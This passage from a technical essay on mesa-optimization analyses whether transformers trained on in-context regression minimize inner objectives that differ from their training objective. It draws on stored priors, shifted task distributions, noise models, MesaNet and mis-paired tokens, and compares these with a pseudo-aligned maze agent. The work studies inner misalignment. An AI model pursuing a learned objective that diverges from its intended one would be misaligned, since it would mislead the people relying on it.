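Trained networks do use these places. In the sequence experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, the gradient step that matched the trained layer had a tuned step size and tuned starting weights. They compare this to model-agnostic meta-learning, an older method that searches for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough. They also designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the penalized least-squares problem in a single step, with a trainable penalty strength for each attention head. For standard transformers, *Transformers as Statisticians*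 (2023) gives a construction that performs ridge regression to any desired precision and comes close to the lowest possible error.

### Two models and one prompt

The simplest case has a single weight w and n inputs, each of them 1 or −1. Since x_i² is always 1, the sum Σ_i x_i y_i equals nw plus noise of variance nσ². One gradient step of size η from zero estimates the weight as η Σ_i x_i y_i, and the mean squared error of this estimate over all tasks is

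(1 − ηn)²τ² + η²nσ².

The term with τ² is the cost of shrinking the weight, and the term with σ² is the cost of letting in noise. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best step size,

η = 1/(n + σ²/τ²).

Ridge regression gives the same estimate, because XᵀX is n here. A single linear attention layer can therefore be an ideal predictor for these tasks, and if it fails after a shift, the architecture is not the cause.

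Suppose we train two such layers on prompts with n = 4 and σ² = 1. The narrow model trains on tasks with τ² = 1 and learns a step of 1/5 = 0.2. The wide model trains on tasks with τ² = 25 and learns a step of 1/4.04, or about 0.248. We then give both models the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 with the targets 2, −1, 0, −1. The sum Σ_i x_i y_i is 4, so least squares would estimate a weight of 1. The narrow model estimates 0.80 and the wide model 0.99.

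The losses that these estimates minimize share a data-fit term, which equals 1.08 at w = 0.80 and 1.00 at w = 0.99. The narrow model adds a penalty of 0.5w², which brings the totals to 1.40 and 1.49. The wide model adds a penalty of 0.02w², for totals of 1.09 and 1.02. The two in-context losses rank the same estimates in opposite order on the same prompt, so for these models the examples do not fully determine the loss.

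Next, give the narrow model new tasks with τ² = 25. Its mean squared error in the weight is

(1 − 0.8)²·25 + 0.2²·4 = 1.00 + 0.16 = 1.16.

The wide model's error on these tasks is 0.25, the lowest any predictor can attain. Most of the narrow model's error comes from shrinking large weights by a fifth. For a query input of 1 or −1, the squared error in the weight equals the squared error in predicting the noise-free target.

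In the earlier example with stretched inputs, the gradient step overshot and the network failed to lower its own loss. Here the narrow model minimizes its penalized loss exactly on every prompt, yet its error on the query is still more than four times the minimum. The opposite mismatch does much less harm. On tasks with τ² = 1, the wide model has an error of 0.245, compared with a minimum of 0.20.

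A defender of the first premise could keep stored ingredients out of the loss by assigning the prior to the optimizer, but then the conclusion would no longer follow. On this description, both models reduce plain squared error, which the prompt does supply, and they differ only in how far they step. This works mathematically because a step of 0.2 on the plain loss gives the same estimate as fully minimizing the penalized loss. But if the plain loss leaves open whether the estimate is 0.80 or 0.99, then showing that the prompt fixes that loss doesn't show that the network's predictions must agree with the base objective.

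Another way to defend the premise is to let the network infer the prior from the prompt. Training did not reward either model for doing this, because each was trained on only one value of τ². If training instead mixed the two kinds of task equally, the best estimate would be an average of the narrow and wide estimates, each weighted by the probability of its prior given the prompt. For the prompt above, the narrow prior has a probability of about 0.75 and the estimate is 0.85. If Σ_i x_i y_i were 20, the wide prior would be almost certain and the estimate would be 4.95.

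*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) derives the same kind of average for noise-free tasks in which the true weights use either all the dimensions or only the first half. The ideal predictor averages the least-squares solutions for the two cases, weighting each by the probability of its case given the prompt. So a prompt can select among priors, but training determines which priors are available and how common each one is.

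### Tests with shifted tasks

With more than one dimension, the training and test tasks can differ in direction as well as in size. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the error of a linear attention layer when the true weights have one covariance matrix in training and another at test time. The formula holds in the limit of many dimensions. One term sums the variance of the test weights over all directions, counting a direction more heavily the less the training weights varied along it. They prove this ordering when the training prompts outnumber the square of the dimension, and conjecture it otherwise. A stored penalty would have this effect, since it shrinks the estimate most along directions where large weights were rare in training.

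In simulations with 120 dimensions and 240 examples per prompt, training on more tasks steadily lowered the error when test tasks came from the training distribution, but could raise it when test tasks were confined to a direction that was weak in training. This may be because the layer learns the training distribution more precisely and so shrinks its estimates more along weak directions.

The formula is for a simplified layer, so Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs on 20-dimensional tasks. Over a range of test distributions, the mismatch term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors. A cruder measure, which multiplies the test covariance by the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96. The details of the formula therefore matter less than the general point that errors are largest where training weights varied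 least.

They found that training on the test distribution is not always best, though it would be for an ideal predictor. In their 100-dimensional example, the variance of the weights falls off as a power of the direction's rank. When the pool of training tasks was small, training with a steeper fall-off than the test distribution's gave lower test error than training with the same one. Too steep a fall-off increased the error, and the benefit shrank as the pool grew. With few tasks, the layer cannot learn the whole covariance matrix, and it does better by learning a few strong directions well. The prior that a network stores is thus an estimate from a finite sample of tasks, and it may differ from the distribution that produced them.

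The tails of the distribution matter too. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on linear regression with weights from Student-t distributions, which are bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produce extreme values far more often. All the training distributions had the same variance, and the test tasks came from a normal distribution whose centre moved further and further from zero. With unlimited training tasks, the normal prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed priors did for large ones. With a small pool of training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost this advantage.

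The logarithm of the prior shows why. For normal weights with variance 1, the penalty in the exponent is w²/2, which is 50 at w = 10 and 200 at w = 20. For a Student-t distribution with the same variance and three degrees of freedom, it is 2·log(1 + w²), or about 9 at w = 10 and 12 at w = 20. A heavy-tailed prior therefore does little to pull a very large estimate toward zero, whereas a normal prior pulls harder as the estimate grows. Azizian and Hasan prove a related general bound for ideal predictors, in which the error in identifying a new task grows with the negative logarithm of that task's density in training, divided by the length of the prompt. Changing the prior leaves the data-fit term the same and changes only the penalty. The penalty can change in form as well as strength, since no choice of λ turns a ridge penalty into a logarithmic one.

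Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, studied an extreme prior in which all the training weights lie in a subspace that contains only some of the possible directions. The prior variance is zero along the remaining directions, so the matching penalty is infinite. With long prompts and enough training data, a linear attention layer learns to form a crude estimate of the weights, proportional to Σ_i y_i x_i, and to project it onto the subspace. This removes everything outside the subspace from the prediction, apart from some noise terms. The layer learns the projection from the training data alone, without a penalty added to its training loss.

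Their formulas for noise-free tasks quantify what the layer gains and loses. In one case, test prompts have four times as many examples as dimensions, and the training pool has half as many tasks as dimensions, with eight training prompts per task for every dimension. If the subspace contains half of all directions, the mean squared error is about 0.15 on new tasks from the subspace and 0.73 on tasks from the whole space. If it contains a tenth of them, the errors are 0.03 and 0.96. Answering zero every time would give an error of 1 on tasks from the whole space, so a layer with an error of 0.96 is barely better. Even unlimited examples in the prompt would only reduce the 0.96 to 0.93, because the projection discards their information about directions outside the subspace.

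The layer can exploit the subspace fully only if training includes more distinct tasks than the subspace has dimensions. In a one-layer softmax model, Takanami and colleagues found no such sharp threshold, but errors on tasks from the subspace again fell as the subspace shrank. On unrestricted tasks, the model did worse than random guessing.

### A prior that changes during training

All of these comparisons use networks at the end of training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed networks during training and found that the implicit prior can change. They drew the true weights from a fixed list, as Raventós and colleagues did, and used a two-layer transformer, eight-dimensional tasks and prompts of up to 16 pairs.

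Networks trained on lists of up to 128 tasks ended up close to the ideal predictor for their list, while those trained on 362 or more tasks ended up close to ridge regression. For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and only later specialized to the list. Its error on new tasks fell and then rose. Panwar and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2024, and Carroll and colleagues call it transient ridge.

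The training loss had the same definition throughout each run. Specializing lowers it, because the list predictor is more accurate on the listed tasks, but makes the network worse on all others. Carroll and colleagues explain the order of events as a trade-off between loss and complexity. On their account, ridge regression is simpler for a network to represent, so training favours it until the list predictor's greater accuracy outweighs its added complexity. Their complexity estimates mostly agree with this. The list predictor's complexity grows with the list and passes that of ridge regression at about the list length where the detour begins. The account also predicts that every network should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with long lists never did, and Carroll and colleagues could not settle why.

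This bears on the objection because the prompt and the training loss together may still not determine what a network minimizes. Two copies of a network with the same training loss can apply different priors to the same prompt because one trained for longer. The longer-trained copy is closer to the base objective on the listed tasks but further from it on new tasks from the same distribution.

### The reply that the prior belongs to the base objective

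A defender of the objection can grant that the network stores a prior but reply that the base objective already contained it. The training loss is an average over tasks, so the task distribution is as much a part of it as the squaring is. When the engineers chose τ² = 1, they put that number into L_train, and training copied it into the network. The first premise then needs only a small amendment to say that the prompt and the task distribution together fix the in-context loss.

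For an ideal predictor on training prompts, the amended premise is correct. The best prediction, m(P), is undefined without a distribution of tasks. In the example with four inputs, plain least squares has an error of 0.25 on tasks with τ² = 1, while the narrow model has an error of 0.20. A network without the penalty would have a higher training loss, so the base objective accounts for the penalty. Trained networks can depart from this ideal, as the small task pools and the transient ridge runs show, but a defender can fairly call those departures failures of training.

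The amendment doesn't help after the prompt distribution shifts. When τ² rises to 25, the narrow model keeps a step size of 0.2, because its weights are frozen and don't adjust to the new distribution. Under the same scoring rule as before, squared error on the query, the best estimate for the example prompt is now 0.99, but the model still outputs 0.80.

This divergence can occur on an ordinary input. Either distribution of weights can produce the prompt with the targets 2, −1, 0, −1, so the narrow model could have been trained on exactly that prompt. Only the mix of tasks behind the prompts has changed. Anyone who objects that the two objectives agree on all training prompts therefore has to add "provided that they come from the training tasks in the training proportions".

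Anyone who accepts the maze agent that seeks red things as an example of divergence has to score the regression network on its new tasks as well. The agent earns the full reward in every training maze, so it counts as pseudo-aligned only if the base objective extends beyond the training distribution. One could instead define the regression network's base objective as the average over tasks with τ² = 1, whatever the network faces later. Then 0.80 would remain the right answer and no shift could reveal a divergence, but the same restriction would rule out pseudo-alignment in the maze.

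The regression network does not take everything from the prompt, because it stores λ in its weights. This removes another apparent difference between it and the maze agent, which has a criterion of its own. It may be more natural to call λ an outdated belief about the tasks than a goal, but the prompt does not supply it in either case.

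## The error measure: why the inner loss need not have the form of the outer one

The objection's second premise is that the two losses have the same form. In the standard noisy experiments, the training loss squares the error on the query, and the in-context loss, apart from its penalty, squares the errors on the context examples. The training loss determines which single number the network should report when the prompt leaves the target uncertain, whereas the noise in the data determines how heavily a misfit on a context example should count. Both losses use squared errors in these experiments because the experimenters chose Gaussian noise.

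### Where each square comes from

For a given prompt, the network minimizes its training loss by outputting the guess with the lowest average loss over the targets the prompt leaves possible. For squared error that guess is m(P), the mean of the possible targets. For absolute error it is the median. Raising a guess slightly moves it closer to every possible target above it and farther, by the same amount, from every target below it, so the best guess has half the probability on each side. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) uses this fact to estimate a conditional median by lowering the expected absolute error.

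The training loss does not determine how probable each possible target is. That follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the probability density of the noise, the examples favour a weight vector w in proportion to the product of p(y_i − w·x_i) over all examples. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum,

Σ_i ρ(y_i − w·x_i), with ρ(r) = −log p(r),

and this sum is the data-fit term. Gaussian noise makes ρ(r) equal to r²/2σ² plus a constant. Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|r|/b), with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, and makes ρ(r) equal to |r|/b plus a constant. The training loss appears nowhere in this calculation. If engineers train a network on absolute error and add Gaussian noise to the targets, the network should still weigh misfits on the examples by their squares.

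### Three readings of one constant

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown constant c three times and reads 0, 0 and 6. This is regression with a single weight and every input equal to 1. Assume all values of c were equally likely beforehand, so no penalty affects the answer, and that the network's task is to guess c itself.

With Gaussian noise, the distribution of c given the readings is a bell curve centred on their average, 2. The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, so the best guess is 2 whether the engineers trained on squared or absolute error.

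With Laplace noise of scale 1, the probability of c is proportional to exp(−2|c| − |c − 6|). Multiplying by e⁶ gives e^(3c) below 0, e^(−c) between 0 and 6, and e^(12−3c) above 6. The areas under the three pieces are 0.333, 0.998 and 0.001, or 1.332 in total. Integrating c times the same curve gives −0.111 + 0.983 + 0.005 = 0.877, so the mean is 0.877/1.332, or about 0.66. The median is 0.40, since half of the area lies below it.

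| Noise in the readings | Best guess under squared training loss | Best guess under absolute training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | 2 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

A network trained on squared error with Laplace noise therefore cannot predict as well as possible if it uses least squares in context. Its data-fit term should contain absolute errors instead.

A ridge penalty with a fixed λ can't reproduce the best guess under Laplace noise for all readings, because the pull of a reading grows with its distance under squared error but not under absolute error. The two answers match on these readings when λ is about 6.1, since 6/(3 + λ) is then 0.66. But if the reading of 6 is changed to 60, the same ridge predictor moves to 6.6, while the best guess under Laplace noise moves only from 0.66 to 0.67.

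The phrase "in-context loss" also fits the Laplace case poorly. The sum of absolute errors is lowest at c = 0, but the best guess is 0.66. As in the example with two listed tasks, the ideal predictor averages over the candidates instead of outputting the minimizer of its data-fit term.

So the second premise is false, but that doesn't establish a divergence. With Gaussian noise and an absolute training loss, the inner and outer error measures differ in form, and the network still gives the best possible guess. The network can also give a worse guess than necessary when both measures use squares. For example, a network trained on squared error with Gaussian noise will answer 2 when it gets the readings 0, 0, 6 from an instrument with Laplace noise. Its expected squared error is then about 2.86, although 1.06 was attainable.

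That prompt is unfavourable. Over all prompts with three such readings, averaging them gives a mean squared error of 0.67 and taking the middle reading gives 0.64, so using the wrong error measure typically adds little error. The relative difference grows with the length of the prompt, and with many readings the average has about twice the squared error of the middle reading.

### Tests with other losses and other noise

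Several groups have trained in-context regressors on losses other than plain squared error. The transformer in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) outputs a predicted mean and an estimate of that prediction's uncertainty at each position. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) needs a whole probability distribution for the target, and trains its regression transformers to output one. The outer loss therefore scores distributions, but for tasks with Gaussian weights the reference predictor is still ridge regression, which is computed from squared errors on the examples.

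Changing the noise tests the data-fit term more directly. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on squared error and drew the noise from Bernoulli, exponential, gamma, Poisson and Student-t distributions. Across all settings, the transformers matched or beat the comparison methods, which included least squares, ridge regression and regression on absolute errors. An earlier study by Cheng and others reported a similar advantage, but Cao and colleagues object that some of its baselines were poorly suited to the noise, and that scoring by squared error alone may favour a network trained on squared error.

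They also treat regression on absolute errors as the maximum-likelihood method for exponential noise, which leaves some doubt about their baselines. Exponential noise is never negative, so the true value can't be above any of the readings, but minimizing absolute error can still give an estimate that is. For the readings 1, 2 and 6, the maximum-likelihood constant is 1, but the sum of absolute errors is lowest at 2. A transformer that beats this baseline hasn't necessarily beaten the best estimator.

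Some of the gains could also come from correcting for the average noise. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have a positive average, and the formula for the absolute-error baseline has no constant term to absorb it. A network could learn this average during training, subtract it from the targets and still use least squares. The overall scores therefore don't show which data-fit term the networks use. Moving a single context target further and further out would be more informative, because the prediction should keep moving under least squares and level off under absolute error.

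Even the standard Gaussian case is disputed. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025) uses prompts from outside the training distribution to argue that transformers do not learn least squares as a general procedure. A network may match least squares on familiar prompts without applying it to every prompt.

### When the architecture leaves no choice

A network can adapt its data-fit term to the noise only if its layers can compute something other than a least-squares step, which a single linear attention layer can't do. The layer's output is η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q), so the prediction changes in proportion to any change in a target. A gradient step from zero on absolute errors would use only the sign of each target, which a layer whose values are linear in the tokens cannot compute.

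Training such a layer with Laplace noise of the same variance doesn't change what it learns. In the earlier example with a single weight and inputs of 1 or −1, the layer's error was (1 − ηn)²τ² + η²nσ², which depends on the noise only through its variance σ², so the best step size η is the same. The layer still uses least squares, however poorly that suits the noise, because it can't implement any other loss.

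*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) reports a similar insensitivity in a deeper linear model with cross-attention between two kinds of data. With infinitely long prompts, the training loss depends on the random variables behind the data only through their means and variances. When the experimenters replaced Gaussian variables with two-valued, uniform, Laplace and shifted exponential ones, the trained models' errors stayed close to the Gaussian results. The targets in this experiment were an exact linear function of the inputs, so the same prediction was best in every case. The experiment therefore shows that training is insensitive to the shape of the distribution, but doesn't measure how much worse a model's predictions are because of it.

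Mahankali and colleagues' theorem on nonlinear targets is stronger, because even the true functions don't match the linear model in the in-context loss. The theorem requires only that rotating the inputs leaves the distribution of functions unchanged and that each function is as likely as its negative. The best single layer still takes a gradient step on the least-squares loss for a linear model, and only the step size η depends on the family of functions.

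The proof follows the one for linear targets, except that the best linear predictor given the context replaces the ridge solution. The two symmetries make all directions equivalent and make terms of the wrong sign average to zero, which leaves the layer with a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i.

As an extreme case of the theorem, let the inputs be single Gaussian numbers and the true function be |x| or −|x|, with equal probability and no noise. One example is enough to tell which function it is, so an ideal predictor makes no errors afterwards. The attention layer's output is linear in the query, so if it is right at 3, it must be wrong at −3. Given the inputs 1 and 2 with the targets 1 and 2, a linear model with w = 1 has an in-context loss of zero but predicts −3 for the query −3, where the correct answer is 3.

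The trained layer avoids this mistake only by predicting 0 for every query. Any nonzero step improves predictions on one side of zero as much as it worsens them on the other, and it adds variance, so the best step size η is 0. Training on the query error can reduce the step size but cannot change the loss on which the layer takes its step. In this architecture, we can learn about the attention layer from the form of the in-context loss, but very little about the criterion that selected the layer's weights.

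Larger transformers can minimize a wider range of inner losses. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues showed that, with suitable weights, a transformer can implement Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and fit generalized linear models, a class that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no targets. These constructions show that such weights exist but leave open whether training will find them.

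In the sequence experiments, training produced transformers that kept least squares without being limited to models linear in the states. When a nonlinear network generated the states, von Oswald and colleagues found that the early MLP layers of their transformers developed features resembling those of the generator, and that the later layers behaved as if they fitted a linear model to these features. Similarly, in the example with |x| and −|x|, an MLP that computes |x_i| would turn the problem into ordinary regression with a weight of 1 or −1, for which squared error is adequate.

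### When one least-squares step recovers the data

Even where squared error is the right measure, one step of gradient descent on it may not be enough. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out when one step is enough for sequences without noise. Each state is a list of complex numbers, and the next state is s_{t+1} = A s_t, where A multiplies each entry by its own complex number of absolute value 1, so the entries rotate in the complex plane without changing size. The sequences differ in A and in the starting state.

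They proved that a one-layer linear attention model trained on next-state prediction, from a suitably structured initialization, learns to take one gradient step from zero on the least-squares loss. This holds if the entries of the starting state are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite moments, as in a standard normal distribution. The trained layer does not predict these sequences well, even though they are simple.

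The reason is the single step size. Let a be the size of one entry of the starting state. When the context is long, the gradient step estimates the corresponding entry of A as η a² times its true value, so the predicted next entry is also η a² times too large or too small. The squared error is a²(1 − η a²)², and averaging it over starting states gives

E[a²] − 2η E[a⁴] + η² E[a⁶].

The training loss is lowest at a step size of η = E[a⁴]/E[a⁶]. For normal starting states with variance σ², E[a⁴] = 3σ⁴ and E[a⁶] = 15σ⁶, so training settles on η = 1/(5σ²). An entry that starts at σ is predicted at one fifth of its true value, one that starts at 2σ at four fifths, and one that starts at 3σ at nine fifths. The average ratio of predicted to true value is one fifth, however long the context. In simulations with five-dimensional states and sequences of length 100, Zheng and colleagues found the predicted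 step size and the predicted ratio.

To recover the data, the layer needs η a² = 1 for every nonzero entry, so all nonzero entries must start with the same absolute value. For long sequences, the paper's moment condition amounts to this requirement. Normally distributed starting states violate it, and the paper lists gamma and Poisson distributions as other cases that fail. In the paper's successful example, each starting state has a single nonzero entry equal to c or −c. Then E[a⁴]/E[a⁶] is 1/c², and the prediction converges to the true next state.

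Ordinary regression prompts have less of this problem because their inputs are drawn independently. The average of x_i x_iᵀ over a long prompt approaches the same matrix for every prompt, so one step size can work for all of them. But in Zheng and colleagues' sequences, the starting state determines the sizes of the entries in every later state.

Squared error is still the right criterion here, because without noise, solving the least-squares problem fully would recover A from enough states. The one-step layer does poorly, as it does on stretched inputs, because it doesn't minimize that error well.

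Other starting distributions can change which step the layer takes, as well as how well that step works. When every sequence starts with a list of ones, the trained layer doesn't take a plain gradient step, and in simulations it seems to take a preconditioned one instead. *On learning linear dynamical systems in context with attention layers* (Vlǎdǎrean, Zhang and Sra, 2026) considers Gaussian noise in both the dynamics and the observations, and again finds that the best single linear attention layer is equivalent to one gradient step on the loss for predicting each observation from the one before it.

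### A language model with least squares built in

One remedy for a poor optimizer is a layer that solves its regression problem completely, such as the mesa-layer of von Oswald and colleagues. This layer uses the keys, values and queries of ordinary attention. It treats each key as an input and its value as the target, finds the linear map Φ with the lowest penalized squared error, and outputs Φ applied to the current query. In their experiments, a network with one softmax attention layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted synthetic sequences better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. One would expect this for the linear sequences, since least squares is the maximum-likelihood estimate there.

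No such argument is available for text. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, nonetheless built language models of up to a billion parameters in which mesa-layers replace attention. At position t, each head of each layer minimizes

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_i ζ_ti ‖v_i − Φk_i‖² + ½ tr(ΦΛΦᵀ),

where i runs over the positions up to t. The factors ζ_ti lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the influence of older tokens, at a rate that depends on the text. Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that sets the penalty for each direction separately. The solution is unique, and the layer computes its effect on the query with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations, usually in 30 steps.

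A MesaNet is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. As it predicts tokens, the model reduces squared distances between internal vectors, so the inner and outer losses differ in form.

Recurrent models carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, and their layers can also be derived from in-context losses. DeltaNet takes one gradient step on the squared error for the latest key and value only. Gated linear attention takes a step on −v_t·(Φk_t) plus a penalty, a loss that rewards alignment between Φk_t and v_t and involves no squared error. All of these models train on the same cross-entropy, so one cannot infer the inner loss from the outer one.

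The group trained each model on the same 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a text dataset, in the same order and with the same surrounding architecture. The usual measure of performance is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. The billion-parameter MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79 over six text collections. Gated DeltaNet, a DeltaNet with forgetting and the closest recurrent competitor, had 13.87, and plain DeltaNet had 14.05. A standard transformer did about as well as MesaNet on average, though it did worse early in a text and better later.

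| Benchmark (billion-parameter models) | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs long context, accuracy in % | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recall of facts from the prompt, accuracy in % | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples, accuracy in % | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The gains over the best recurrent models are modest, and the transformer stays far ahead on recall. Solving the inner problem exactly evidently helps with language but isn't decisive.

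How the inner loss weights errors seems to matter more than how completely the layer minimizes it. The original mesa-layer also solved its least-squares problem to the optimum, but it could not be trained with forgetting, so old tokens kept their full weight. In a model of about 400 million parameters, its perplexity on SlimPajama was about 3.2 points, or some 23 percent, higher than the new version's. Both layers minimize squared error, and von Oswald and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the weighting of the terms.

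The inner problems also vary within one model. For some heads, the equations stay easy to solve however long the text is. But every layer has one or two heads whose equations become steadily harder as the text grows, and those heads often apply almost no forgetting. A solver that stops once its error is small enough can exploit this variation. With a suitable threshold, it matched the 30-step model using about nine steps on average.

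### Did the designers choose the objective?

An obvious objection to using MesaNet as evidence is that a mesa-objective has to come out of training, and training did not produce the least-squares objective here. Engineers wrote the minimization into the layer, so it would be there even in an untrained network with random weights. On this view, both of MesaNet's objectives are programmed, and neither is a mesa-objective.

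According to the paper, training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". The designers fixed the squared error, the linear map and the solver. Training determined the matrices that turn tokens into keys, values and queries, along with the penalty Λ and the rule for forgetting. Together, these define what the layer fits. If the value matrix were zero, every target would be zero, Φ = 0 would minimize the loss on every text, and the layer would contribute nothing. An untrained MesaNet solves its regression problems as exactly as a trained one, but the problems are random and their solutions don't help predict the next word.

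I would put it more narrowly than the paper does.

MesaNet's designers chose the form of the in-context loss, while its content was learned in training. The complaint is therefore fair about the squared error, and MesaNet is no evidence that training on text leads a network to use one. But it does show that minimizing a squared error inside the network can help reduce a quite different outer loss, which is enough to contradict the second premise.

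It also shows how loosely the two losses can be connected. In the regression experiments, the in-context targets y_i are the same kind of quantity as the target on the query, so one can compare the losses by checking which guess minimizes each. In a MesaNet, the in-context targets are internal vectors, so one has to run the rest of the network and look at the probability of the next token to find out whether a better fit improves the prediction. The mathematics does not guarantee that a better fit will raise this probability on a particular text, even one from the training set.

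On average, fitting the values more closely does seem to lower the cross-entropy. When the group cut the number of solver steps in a trained model, every head fitted its values less closely and the cross-entropy rose, most of all for tokens late in the text. The test has a weakness, because the other layers had been trained with 30-step solutions, and any change to those solutions might have raised the cross-entropy.

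## Which pairs the loss counts: a case where the model fits the wrong examples

A sum of squared errors requires a list of input-target pairs. A plain sequence has no labels for these pairs, so a network that fits a linear model to it must first identify which tokens are inputs and which are their targets. Von Oswald called the resulting list the "mesa-dataset" in the 2023 talk. The simplest way to build it is with a sliding window, which pairs each element with the next one as its target. Transformers trained on next-token prediction learn a rule of this kind, which can put the wrong pairs into the loss when the prompt is unfamiliar.

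### How the first layer makes pairs

A gradient step multiplies each target by its own input, so an attention layer can take the step only if both are in the same token. In a sequence s_1, s_2, s_3, …, each token starts with only one state. Token binding copies the previous state into the current token. The network can do this by position alone. It adds a position code to the key and query vectors, and training can make each query match the key of the previous position, whatever the states are. Softmax gives nearly all the weight to one very high score, so the layer outputs an almost exact copy.

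Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, proved that a transformer with a two-headed softmax layer can build such joined tokens to any precision. They still call it a strong assumption that a trained network's early layers will do this.

The evidence is good for the networks of von Oswald and colleagues. They trained seven-layer softmax transformers on plain sequences and examined the first layer's output. Linear probes recovered the previous state from the current token almost perfectly, but did much worse on earlier states. Attention scores, averaged over 2,048 sequences, were high for the current and previous tokens and near zero elsewhere. The layer's output was also sensitive mainly to changes in these two tokens. When the researchers replaced single softmax layers with linear ones, every layer except the first behaved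 much as before, as long as the states had enough dimensions. These results are consistent with the first layer copying and the later layers doing regression.

Training also adapts the rule to the task. In some experiments the network received only five numbers per step, computed from a hidden state of fifteen. Predicting the next observation then takes at least three consecutive observations, even without noise. In networks trained on these sequences, the probes could recover four earlier observations from one token. So the architecture doesn't determine what counts as an input.

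However, the attention pattern in the first layer does not depend on the data. In a training sequence, one neighbour always helps to predict the other, but the layer joins neighbours even when neither does.

### Regression prompts for a network trained on sequences

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained networks a different task without changing their weights. They drew a random orthogonal matrix W, as in training, and independent normal inputs x_i, and computed the targets y_i = W x_i. The prompt listed them as x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, and so on. After each x_i, they compared the network's output with y_i.

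In these prompts, unlike in a training sequence, W links only x_i to y_i. The next input, x_{i+1}, is drawn at random, independently of y_i, but the sliding window still pairs them. A prompt with n examples therefore yields n true pairs (x_i, y_i) and n − 1 false pairs (y_i, x_{i+1}). Adding a query creates another false pair, from the last target to the query.

The networks learned from these prompts, since their error fell as examples accumulated. They also learned a second task when it followed the first in the same prompt. But they predicted less well than regression on the true pairs would, and their error rose for a while before it fell. As a control, von Oswald and colleagues fitted a linear model by ordinary least squares to all the consecutive pairs, including the false ones. Its error followed a similar curve, with the same early rise. The control uses no attention or training,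 so false pairs are enough to cause both effects. A hybrid network with a mesa-layer, which solves its least-squares problem exactly, also did worse than it should have, so a weak optimizer is probably not the cause.

The smallest example is the prompt 1, 2, 1, 2, in which both inputs are 1 and both targets are 2. For a single weight, least squares divides the sum of the input-target products by the sum of the squared inputs. The true pairs give w = (2 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 2. Including the false pair (2, 1) adds 2 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, so w = 6/6 = 1.

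| Weight | Loss on the true pairs | Loss on all consecutive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| w = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A model that fits the consecutive pairs gets a much lower loss at w = 1 than at w = 2, and predicts half the correct value for every query. This is the counterpart of the blue door in the maze example. Unlike with the stretched inputs, a better fit to the in-context loss makes the prediction worse. (If the query itself is 3, it adds the pair (2, 3), which moves w to 1.2 and the prediction to 3.6. The correct answer is 6.)

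The early rise has a similar cause. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the prompt contains one example, x_1 = y_1 = 0.5, and the query 2. The window produces the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and least squares gives w = (0.25 + 1)/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2.5. The prediction is therefore 5, while the correct answer is 2. Guessing 0 regardless of the prompt would give a smaller error. With more examples, the products from the false pairs have random signs and largely cancel, so the estimate becomes steadier, though it may not converge to the right value.

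The match with the control is between average error curves, which can be similar for two different algorithms. Reordering the examples would be a sharper test, because it changes the false pairs but not the true ones. For instance, the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) both fit w = 2. In the order 1, 2, 3, 6, fitting the consecutive pairs gives w = 26/14, or about 1.86. In the order 3, 6, 1, 2, it gives 26/46, or about 0.57. If a network fits consecutive pairs, reordering should shift its predictions by amounts we can calculate in advance.

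Large language models sometimes show the same rise and fall in error, which researchers call early ascent. Von Oswald and colleagues present false pairs as one cause, and *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) derives another. When a model has seen only a few examples, it may retrieve a task from pretraining that resembles the new one but gives the wrong answers. The paper proves that error must then rise at first if predictions based on the misleading task are worse than those made with no examples, and if the pretraining tasks are clustered tightly enough. In one simulation, retrieval dominated for the first 32 examples. An early rise in a language model's error is therefore weak evidence that the model pairs its tokens wrongly.

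### A separator between the examples

Von Oswald and colleagues also tried to fix the failure without changing the network's weights. They inserted the same separator token after every example, so that the prompt read x_1, y_1, separator, x_2, y_2, separator, and so on. They tuned the separator, a single vector, for 5,000 steps to lower the regression error, and this improved the predictions considerably. They then tuned a 20-token prefix for the whole prompt, which seemed to help further with the early examples.

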